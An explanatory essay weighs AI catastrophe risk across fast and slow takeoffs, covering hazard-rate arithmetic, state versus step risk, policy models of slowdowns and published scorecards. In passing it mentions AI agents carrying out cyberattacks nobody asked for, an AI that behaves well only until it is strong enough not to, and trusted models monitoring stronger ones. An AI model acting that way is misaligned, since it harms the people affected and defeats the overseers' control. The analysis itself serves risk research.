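# Weighing total catastrophe risk across AI takeoff speeds: scorecards, models and what their verdicts depend on

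## What takeoff speed means and how risk is measured

In the study of AI risk, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or from automating AI research, to ability far beyond any human's. Estimates of its length range from an afternoon to a century. The length matters because it may change the odds of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible global disaster such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. People can partly choose the length, because companies can train new models more slowly and governments can require them to.

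A slower takeoff may be safer, but extra time also has drawbacks, and some of the clearest accounts of them come from people who want a slowdown. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spend the time on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, holds that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the United States would lose its lead first if it slowed down alone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that a company that built a very powerful system and then held it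 back for safety would stand a good chance of losing it to a leak or theft.

A slower takeoff gives researchers more time, but it also lengthens the period in which dangerous systems exist and lets more competitors catch up. It is not obvious whether total risk rises or falls as a result. Working that out requires a definition of takeoff length precise enough to vary in a model, and a common unit for adding up the dangers.

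### Where the clock starts and stops

CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes takeoff speed from AI timelines. Timelines concern when advanced AI arrives, and takeoff speed concerns how quickly it progresses after that, so a takeoff that begins next year could still last a decade. The chapter also separates speed from continuity. Progress can be very fast and still follow a smooth, predictable curve, or it can be slow and come in jumps. Writers often use "fast takeoff" for both speed and suddenness, which has caused much misunderstanding.

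The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, a research group, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, which leaves a takeoff of three weeks unclassified. Usage has changed since then. CeSIA's textbook describes a takeoff over months or years as slow, so a two-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms and slow in CeSIA's. A duration also means little unless its start and end are defined, and AI Impacts says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred at all are usually ambiguous.

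Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is equivalent to growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects a slow takeoff partly on common-sense grounds. He reasons that whoever can build an astonishing machine today could probably have built a slightly less astonishing one a little earlier, and that the lesser machine would already have changed the economy.

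Other forecasters track AI abilities instead of output. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a series of increasingly capable AIs. An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. A top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, the highest level, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

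*Takeoff length* is the calendar time between a stated first milestone and a stated last one, and a slow takeoff is a long one. The milestones can change even within one group. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave odds on the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, but in August 2026 the project was timing Automated Coder to TED-AI. It also described an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Read literally, that is an easier bar than replacing the whole staff, since a company might value the AI more than the engineers and still want both. An easier first milestone is reached earlier, which makes the measured length of the same takeoff longer.

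The same takeoff can be slow on one definition and fast on another. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows how, by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. As an invented example, suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of world output and grows fourfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. In the first three and a half years, world output rises by only about a quarter. A year later, AI makes up a third of the economy, and total output has grown by 67 percent over the preceding four years, short of a doubling. It then doubles in the next twelve months. This takeoff is fast on Christiano's test, although the AI sector needed about four and a half years of steady growth to get there, which is moderate on Bostrom's definition and slow on CeSIA's. The result of Christiano's test is also sensitive to the growth rate. If the AI part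 triples every year instead of quadrupling, a four-year doubling does come first and the takeoff is slow.

Conversely, a takeoff can be fast by the milestones but slow by output. AI might pass from Automated Coder to TED-AI in six months while factories, regulators and customers take a decade to adapt.

For measuring catastrophe risk, it is better to time takeoff by what AI systems can do than by growth figures, because a system able to seize control would be dangerous even if it had not yet shown up in those figures. The final milestone still has to be chosen carefully. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six milestones people measure the time to, including a particular capability, an impact in the physical world, visible AI takeover, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return matters most for risk, but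 it is also the one people are least likely to recognise as they pass it, so capability milestones have to stand in for it.

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the end point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey in which AI researchers' median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the machines. Agreeing on definitions would not end the argument, because Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training often still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk from the same data.

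### From hazard to probability

The *hazard rate* is the chance that catastrophe happens in a given month, provided it has not happened already. Because of that condition, the monthly chances cannot be added to get the probability for a year. A catastrophe in March, for example, rules out a first one in April. At 10 percent a month, adding them would give an impossible 120 percent for the year.

The *cumulative hazard*, written H, is the hazard rate summed over the period. Cumulative hazards can be added together, and H determines the probability of catastrophe.

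P = 1 − e^(−H)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and e^(−H) is the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. At 10 percent a month, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent. The formula H = −ln(1 − P) converts a probability back to H, so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

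| Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.36 | 30% |
| 0.69 | 50% |
| 1.39 | 75% |
| 2.30 | 90% |

The two columns nearly match for small risks, but the gap widens as the risk grows. Suppose a safety measure lowers H by 0.1. If H starts at 0.12, the measure cuts the probability from 11 percent to 2 percent. If H starts at 1.39, it cuts the probability from 75 percent to a little over 72 percent. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree on how much a measure lowers the hazard and still disagree on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe.

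Published estimates are usually probabilities, which the formula converts to rates. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. A 10 percent risk over a year gives an H of 0.105, or an average hazard rate of about 0.9 percent a month. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within the year at about one in three if nobody slows down, so on that view the hazard rate presumably starts below that average and climbs. The yearly probability depends only on H, the total over the year, and not on how the risk is spread across the months.

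### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

Some risks grow with time, as when a bicycle left unlocked outside a station becomes more likely to be stolen the longer it stands there. Other risks come from a single event, such as jumping a stream. Waiting on the bank for an hour first doesn't change a hiker's chance of falling in, unless the hiker uses the hour to find a narrower place to jump.

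The bicycle's danger is a *state hazard*, which builds up the longer someone stays in a given condition. The hiker's is a *step hazard*, which comes with each move to a new condition, however long the move takes. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book and notes that some authors call the second kind "transition risk". Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which, without any effort at deflection, is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. For step risks, there is no general presumption for or against prolonging the transition.

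The entry offers AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but a good part of the danger from AI builds up over time, as with the bicycle. The length of a takeoff therefore matters in itself, and not only because of what people do with the time. A model can be stolen for as long as it sits on a company's servers, which is Christiano's worry about holding systems back. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Each additional month that systems with that ability and those faults are running adds to the chance of this happening. Training a more capable system also adds a step risk, because its aims may go wrong in some new way.

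In the simplest case, with a constant state hazard, the two parts combine like this:

H = (state hazard per month × months of takeoff) + total step hazard

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a twelve-month takeoff has a state hazard of 1 percent a month and step hazards that total 0.30. H is then 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42, and the probability of catastrophe is about 34 percent. If the same gain in capability takes twenty-four months, the state part doubles to 0.24 and the step part stays at 0.30, so slowing down raises the probability to about 42 percent.

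The slower takeoff comes out riskier here because the calculation assumes that nobody learns anything in the extra year. If safety research in that year halves the step hazard to 0.15, H falls to 0.39 and the probability of catastrophe to 32 percent, slightly lower than in the fast takeoff. To break even, the research has to remove 0.12 of step hazard, two fifths of the original amount. It could remove less and still break even if it also lowered the monthly state hazard, which it might do by making models harder to steal, for instance.

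### What the extra months change

Models of takeoff risk turn on three quantities: research time at each capability level, the number of developers, and response lag.

Research time is counted separately at each capability level because a month spent studying weak systems may reveal little about strong ones. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. Lifland also values research time but expects less safety from each month of it. He does not believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI.

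Slower takeoffs tend to involve more developers. A fast takeoff favours the front-runner, as CeSIA notes, while a slow one gives others time to catch up. More developers mean more systems that could go wrong and more pressure to cut corners. The front-runner's *lead* is the time a rival would need to catch up if the front-runner stopped. A slowdown shorter than the lead reduces it, while a longer one puts the rival in front unless the rival slows down too.

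*Response lag* is the time between a danger becoming detectable and an effective response taking hold. When users find a way to trick a language model into ignoring its safety rules, the developer can patch the weakness in the next version. CeSIA points out that this works only if there is a next version before the system becomes too powerful to modify safely. Christiano doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice things going wrong and respond. If a danger becomes detectable on the first day of takeoff and the response takes six months, a three-month takeoff ends before the response takes hold, while in a two-year takeoff the response is in place for the last eighteen months.

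## Deciding what is being compared

Two people who disagree about whether a slower takeoff is safer may be comparing different things. One may be asking whether the world is safer if AI progress turns out to be slow, and the other whether a government should slow it down. One may count only AI takeover, while the other includes war. Before weighing the risks, an analyst has to decide what makes the takeoff slow, which catastrophes count, over what period, and what else may change with the speed.

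### Slow by nature or slowed on purpose

Whether a takeoff that happens to be slow is safer is a different question from whether people can make a given takeoff safer by slowing it down. Similarly, patients with slow-growing tumours tend to live longer, partly because such tumours are often a milder disease. A drug that slows an aggressive tumour may help, but the tumour is still aggressive.

A naturally slow takeoff may also be a sign that the technology differs from that of a fast one. Suppose progress is slow because each gain in ability requires a much larger data centre. Few organisations can then afford the most dangerous systems, and governments can see the data centres being built. If progress is instead fast because of a few clever algorithms, a regulation that stretches the takeoff over three years does not make those algorithms harder to copy.

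The forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares worlds in which takeoff happens to be fast or slow. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy and society well before it becomes superhuman, so people meet the most dangerous systems in a world that is already very strange. The post concludes that this is not clearly safer, although good outcomes seem more likely on the whole. That conclusion does not automatically apply to a deliberate slowdown. A pause in training would give society a similar chance to adapt only if companies kept selling their existing models. They would do so under the simplest proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

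A deliberate slowdown can also have side effects that a naturally slow takeoff lacks. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security could shift research from civilian companies to the military, and enforcement could require a powerful apparatus of control. Unused computing power may also pile up, making progress very fast once the pause ends.

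How much a policy slows a takeoff can depend on how fast the takeoff would be without it. AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. This rule would slow progress a lot in a fast takeoff, where a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest one, and less in a takeoff that is already slow. AI Futures Project considers fast takeoffs riskier, so it counts this as an advantage.

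Deciding whether to slow down requires more than a forecast of risk. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can know an event has a 20 percent chance of happening and still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

Conversely, some models can estimate the effect of slowing down but cannot compare naturally fast and slow takeoffs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of irreversible loss of control. Both figures come from AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example of what risk assessors might conclude. The paper then models a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed and again sets the risk to 75 percent.

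The 36-month takeoff contains twice as many months of safety research as the 18-month one, so Gan has to make the AI more dangerous to bring the risk back to 75 percent. Without any safety research, running the final system would lead to catastrophe after about eleven days on average in the 18-month version and little more than three days in the 36-month version. Because Gan assumes that both takeoffs are equally risky, the model cannot be used to test whether naturally slow takeoffs are safer. It can still be used to estimate how much a slowdown would reduce the risk in each case. Under one set of assumptions about safety research, an immediate twelve-month pause lowers the risk by about 45 percentage points in the 18-month takeoff and 44 in the 36-month one.

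### Which catastrophes count

The 75 percent figure covers only AI takeover. Other dangers also add to the cumulative hazard, by amounts that may grow or shrink as takeoff gets longer. Suppose that slowing down for a year lowers the cumulative hazard from takeover by 0.20. If misuse and war together carry a hazard of 1 percent a month, the extra year adds 0.12, and the slowdown still reduces total risk. At 2 percent a month, the extra year adds 0.24, and the slowdown raises total risk.

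Misuse means people using AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a new biological weapon. Including misuse in the comparison tends to weaken the case for a long takeoff, because attackers have more time with capable systems before anyone builds something able to stop them. Bostrom worries that systems just short of human-level ability could spread the means to make such weapons or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war, so he favours keeping waits fairly short once these systems exist. But defenders can also use the time, and AI Futures Project lists building safeguards against misuse as another reason to slow down. Whether including misuse favours a faster or slower takeoff therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the extra time.

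The effect of a longer takeoff on the risk of war is also unclear, because it prolongs a tense rivalry but leaves more time to negotiate. According to the summary *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that gradual progress would make the danger visible in existing systems, and that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

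Including the risk that a few people seize power usually favours a slower takeoff. Ord argues that when progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself and progress speeds up sharply, the first company to reach that point could effectively be many years ahead. A deliberate slowdown might lose some of this benefit, however. Bostrom notes that moving AI work into the military could increase the risk of a coup.

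A comparison can also include background dangers, which would exist without AI but which advanced AI might remove. Including them favours speed, though how much depends on the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. This assumes that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk, and that alignment research would take about 50 years to bring that risk close to zero. By comparison, a year's delay adds only 0.0001 percentage points of risk from natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and roughly 0.001 points each from nuclear war and climate change.

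On those figures, delay is clearly better. The paper's strongest argument for hurrying is that other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, might soon let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. To cancel the benefit of delay, such dangers would have to add about one percentage point of risk a year. A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century, so the argument for speed holds only if these other technologies are very dangerous.

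In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more general argument for development. They argue that stagnation is not safe if some dangerous technology already exists, and that faster progress can lower total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. Their result concerns technology in general, so it supports a faster AI takeoff only to the extent that AI delivers protection soon enough to make up for the dangers it brings.

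Bostrom goes further and counts ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its arrival. Launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. When Bostrom adds safety progress to the calculation, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for less than a decade.

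That calculation includes only people alive today, so extinction counts as the loss of their remaining years and not of all later generations. Someone who also values future generations could reasonably accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on that view. Two people could therefore disagree about his 97 percent even if they agree on how dangerous AI is.

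### When counting starts and stops

A count that starts at the Automated Coder milestone leaves out everything before it, which matters if a slowdown begins early. AI Futures Project expects early intervention to delay Automated Coder more than it lengthens the takeoff that follows. If so, the count would leave out most of the added time and whatever research and danger came with it.

Ending the count at the last milestone assumes that the danger ends there. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes this because, once superintelligence exists, either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned system can prevent all others. Gan's main scenario also stops at the last milestone, which might be justified because an AI better than top human experts, if still under control, could help align its successors.

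Dropping the assumption that danger ends with the takeoff can reverse a ranking. Gan compares several rules, each set to delay development by up to a year. Under that assumption, a pause with all computing power going to customers lowers the risk by 12.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 10.5 points from a cap on monthly risk. If danger continues after the takeoff and fades as safety research advances, the pause lowers the risk by 11.8 points and the cap by 52.3. Requiring companies to do AI research with older models also lowers the risk more in this case, by 29.8 points rather than 6.8. More of the delay from the cap and the older-model rule comes late in the takeoff, and safety knowledge gained then protects people throughout the dangerous period that follows.

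The danger may not end so neatly. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so existential risk first rises and then falls. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, according to a forum *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. Growing richer might then do little to reduce them.

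Stopping at a fixed date can also mislead by leaving out part of a slow takeoff's risk. If one takeoff lasts one year and another lasts four, and each has a cumulative hazard of 0.69 spread evenly over its length, both have a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. A comparison that stops after two years includes all of the fast takeoff's hazard but only half of the slow one's, which gives the slow one a probability of 29 percent. The slow takeoff then looks much safer, even though the total risk is the same.

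Following each takeoff to its last milestone avoids that mistake but can introduce another if the comparison includes background dangers such as nuclear war. The slow takeoff then includes four years of nuclear risk and the fast one only one year. That is fair only if superintelligence removes the risk of nuclear war. Otherwise people in the fast world also face that risk for the other three years, so the comparison should follow both worlds to the same date.

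An analyst also has to decide when a takeover has happened. AI Futures Project gives possible thresholds ranging from a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. A late threshold is easier to agree on, but the point of no return may come long before it, so an analyst who uses one could count a takeoff as safe after that point had passed.

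### What to hold fixed

Takeoff length rarely changes alone. AI may also arrive at a different time, more developers may take part, and researchers may know more about safety when the takeoff begins.

Arrival date is especially hard to separate from speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for early arrival. For a takeoff of a given length, later arrival looks safer, so the case depends on early arrival making a slow takeoff more likely. It might do so because developers would have less spare computing power to use for a sudden jump. Sceptics reply that developers can still greatly expand their use of computing power over the next few years, enough to make a sudden jump possible.

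Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts the opposite relationship, with a slower takeoff if AI automates its own research only by 2045 than if it does so early. By 2045, China and the United States are also equally likely to lead, AI has probably been part of ordinary economic life for some time, and the safety community has had 20 more years to prepare. So even if the 2045 world is safer, the slower takeoff may explain little of the difference.

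The *effect of speed alone* is the change in risk when takeoff length changes and everything else stays the same. The *total effect* also includes whatever the change in length brings about. Suppose that a longer takeoff allows more safety research but also gives a second developer time to catch up, with these invented numbers:

- **Speed alone:** H falls from 0.50 to 0.40, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 39 to 33 percent.
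- **Total effect:** the second developer adds 0.15, so H rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the probability rises from 39 to 42 percent.

A government that can slow only its own companies needs to look at the total effect, because the second developer will catch up. A government that could slow both developers might be able to get the 33 percent. Neither government should count benefits that accompany slow takeoffs but aren't caused by them. For example, if later arrival makes takeoff slower, slow takeoffs will tend to follow more years of preparation, but slowing a takeoff that has already begun won't add those years.

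Gan keeps much of this fixed. In both the 18-month and 36-month versions, safety knowledge starts from zero at Automated Coder. The rival appears in the model only as a twelve-month limit on any delay. The results are therefore closer to the effect of speed alone than to the total effect.

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Gan tests the cap on monthly risk when safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario. If the AI systems are as dangerous as before, the weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the cap lowers it to 88.1 percent. If Gan instead adjusts the danger of the systems to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the cap raises it to about 82 percent. The finding that the cap raises risk when safety research is weak therefore depends on holding the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

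### A checklist for published verdicts

- Does the author compare takeoffs that are naturally fast and slow, or the same takeoff with and without a slowdown?
- If the verdict comes from a model, did the author give every takeoff length the same full-speed risk?
- Which catastrophes count, and would any of the missing ones grow or shrink with a longer takeoff?
- Do only people alive today matter, or future generations as well?
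- When does counting start and stop, and how much danger remains afterwards?
- Which of arrival date, number of developers and initial safety knowledge can change with takeoff length?

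## Scoring fast and slow takeoff factor by factor

The simplest way to weigh fast takeoff against slow is a scorecard. It lists the ways speed affects risk, marks which speed each one favours and how strongly, and ends with an overall judgment. Published scorecards usually give arguments but no numbers.

### The 2014 scorecard and its two pieces of advice

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that people had argued much more about which takeoff speed was more likely than about which was preferable. They preferred a slow takeoff, which they defined as taking years or decades, to a fast one taking days, weeks or months.

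One reason was that nobody doing early safety research knew what form advanced AI would take, so specific work might turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would work for a time with a much clearer idea of the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also have time to spread, so public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of work might grow hundreds of times over. Some research has to be done in sequence, however many people join in, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the extra volume to matter more.

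They were less sure of their remaining reason, that a slow takeoff would probably leave many comparable AI systems controlled by different groups. Developers would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. This would at least preserve something like the existing balance of power for a while. It would also make the world less dependent on any single AI, which might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to.

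Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded from this that people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence the speed, but should aim early safety research at a fast one. A slow takeoff will attract plenty of safety work anyway, so a little more adds less. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of total safety work lowers the cumulative hazard by the same amount, and that researchers complete 10 years of work in a fast takeoff and 1,000 in a slow one. An extra year of work then does about 95 times as much good in the fast takeoff. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 10 percent chance of happening, spending that year preparing for it does about ten times as much expected good as preparing for a slow one.

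A reader asked whether this depends on how hard alignment is. If it is so hard that ten years of work achieve nothing, an eleventh probably won't help either, and the effort might do more good in a slow takeoff. The reply was that this calls for only a modest correction, because nobody's arguments about the difficulty of alignment were solid enough to rule out that it is easier than that.

Forethought revisited the question in January 2026 for early and late arrival dates, expecting early arrival to bring a faster takeoff. It also estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which the 2014 advice had left out. Forethought put that value 30 to 50 percent higher if AI fully automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points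 in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage the larger cut. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend large sums usefully in so little time.

Preparing for a fast takeoff can conflict with trying to avoid one, as an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord shows. Neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain, would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design. Some safety advocates opposed it because that would make it bad to have in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand may also have more trouble improving itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would miss that benefit.

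### Learning from weaker systems

In a slow takeoff, researchers can experiment on systems that are not yet dangerous. Each new AI is also a smaller step up from one that people know to be safe, so it is less likely to be suddenly catastrophic, and engineers are more likely to notice a problem in time. According to Forethought, the most workable ways of preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to restrain stronger ones, for example by monitoring them or strengthening critical systems against attack. These methods work less well if capabilities rise quickly.

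The best reply, which Amodei made about a pause in 2023, is that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, particularly if developers change how they build AI in between. Users may also stop checking an AI that is nearly always right, just as people rarely redo a calculator's sums by hand. They would then probably miss its occasional subtle mistakes.

This objection matters for deliberate slowdowns too. AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a* recommends a detailed plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of the plan's co-authors argues in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* that the length of a slowdown is an imperfect guide to how much it helps. A long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have produced safety research that was mostly useless afterwards.

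The essay suggests looking at how much safety work people do on the relevant kind of AI, how much AI helps them do it, and how much efficiency developers can give up. For example, developers might agree to build only models that reason in readable text, and use more computing power to make up for the lost performance. A five-year slowdown that did all this well could reduce takeover risk far more than a ten-year one that stopped at a low level of capability. An early or badly run slowdown could do harm by using up political support or a lead over rivals. A scorecard for a deliberate slowdown therefore needs a range of scores for research, depending on how people would use the time.

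### Warnings and outside control

A slower takeoff gives institutions time to react. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very rapid change would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI, includes the claim that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond to early signs. Forethought's note on arrival dates adds that institutions in a slower takeoff are more likely to have AI help working out what to do. Forethought expects the biggest benefit for dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics.

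Extra time helps only if people act on the warnings. The forum post that compared naturally fast and slow takeoffs argues that, if adoption is gradual, people are more likely to dismiss the warnings as alarmist than to act on them. Every advance that passes without a disaster will seem to prove the worriers wrong. In the past, people have mostly given up technologies that were doing visible harm or were easy to do without. DDT nearly wiped out several species of birds, for example, and airships were already losing to aeroplanes before the Hindenburg disaster. AI would be much harder to give up once the economy depended on it.

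One reader of the post pointed out a counterexample. People decided against human cloning mainly on ethical grounds, without waiting for an accident. But cloning had never become part of the economy, so it is better evidence that people can stop a technology early than that they could stop AI halfway through a slow takeoff. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of Plan A, offers a more hopeful view. It predicts, with little confidence, that warnings will become frightening enough to push governments towards an agreement.

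A slow takeoff may also allow outsiders to spot an unsafe project and stop it, whereas in a fast one everyone depends on the care taken by a single team. The size of this advantage depends on how well institutions would intervene, and their record is mixed. Pollution rules did much to reduce acid rain but have not prevented climate change, and the response to Covid-19 was not encouraging. The forum post's most successful example is the Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily limited some potentially dangerous research until they knew more. But their field was fairly small and had far less money at stake than AI companies do now.

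To intervene, outsiders also have to see what is happening. Sarma and colleagues note that if capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly through the economy, outsiders would see little of the progress until companies decided to release their systems. A takeoff that looked slow from outside could leave outsiders no more able to intervene than a fast one.

### Power and competition

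Ord argues that steady progress keeps one company from pulling far ahead. This favours a slow takeoff, but the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Forethought estimated, for different arrival dates, the chance of extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.

Mia, one of the two people who made the estimates, put the chance of a coup if the United States gains a decisive advantage at 22 percent if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 10 percent by 2035 and 7 percent by 2045, partly because later arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. But Mia also thought China more likely to gain the advantage if AI arrives later, with chances of 10, 30 and 50 percent for the same three dates, and expected extreme concentration in about half of those cases. After weighting by Mia's chances of each country gaining the advantage, an American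 advantage contributes about 19 percentage points of risk in 2027 and 2 in 2045, while a Chinese advantage contributes 5 and 25. The total risk is therefore about as high in 2045 as in 2027, although a slower takeoff reduces the chance of a coup after an American advantage.

The Chinese part of that estimate reflects later arrival more than a slower takeoff, but a deliberate slowdown could have a similar effect. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and would make new algorithms public. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race, and Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still expects Plan A to reduce takeover risk by much more than it increases this danger.

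In the discussion *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A accepts that the two governments could start with the plan and move to a more authoritarian version. They reply that other plans have the same weakness, and that Plan A at least gives the public more information and spreads leading AI across more companies and countries.

Having more rivals also adds pressure to cut corners, which may grow if AI becomes profitable early in a slow takeoff. If safe systems cost 10 percent more to build, a few young laboratories might pay the extra, while a trillion-dollar company would probably need heavy public pressure to do so. But a slow takeoff also makes small accidents more likely to happen before a large one, and these could frighten customers and regulators into demanding more care. Companies also want AI that does what they ask, so if safety added only 1 percent to the cost, most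 might pay it even without that pressure. The score for racing therefore depends partly on how cheap researchers can make safety, an effect that formal race models can show in more detail.

Even if one developer builds a well-behaved AI, it might not stop others from building dangerous ones, especially if its makers taught it to respect human independence. People might also make an AI that worked well unsafe by changing its goals.

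### Longer exposure and unreviewed steps

Forethought's estimates give little weight to the longer exposure to misuse and war in a slow takeoff. Mia put the chance of avoiding catastrophes other than takeover at 97 percent if full automation comes by 2027 and 95 percent if it comes by 2045. Will, the other estimator, put it at 98.5 and 95.5 percent. The differences are small for an 18-year delay, partly because the delay also gives people time to prepare defences against biological weapons.

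War could be most likely at an intermediate takeoff speed. Mia suggests that in a very fast takeoff, one side might gain a decisive advantage before the other had considered war. A very slow takeoff would leave time to negotiate treaties. A scorecard that compared only these two extremes would not show the higher risk in between.

The least familiar argument for a fast takeoff is that it may give people a clear moment of decision. The forum post on fast and slow takeoffs cites two precedents. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, ran its particle collider, people feared that it might cause a global catastrophe. In both cases experts investigated the danger, concluded it was not a serious threat, and went ahead. Each case had one obvious threshold, so it was natural to stop and check before crossing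 it. A slow takeoff may have no such threshold, and researchers may take each small step without a careful review.

The risks of small steps can add up. If each of twenty steps has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 33 percent, even though each step might seem acceptable by itself. A single leap to the same level of capability would be safer if careful review kept its risk to 25 percent. But if people also reviewed the small steps and halved the risk of each, the total would fall to 18 percent.

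The precedents are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if the experts had been less reassuring, and their safe outcomes do not show that the checks were good enough. Governments could also create a threshold in a slow takeoff by requiring an outside review before each increase in capability. The argument is therefore stronger against an unsupervised slow takeoff than against a planned slowdown.

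### The case for slow takeoff and early arrival

Someone can prefer a slow takeoff and still want AI to arrive soon. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has written that many people consider this combination the safest. In 2023, two writers outside OpenAI reconstructed the reasoning as persuasively as they could, in the case for early arrival described earlier, but they were not fully convinced by it.

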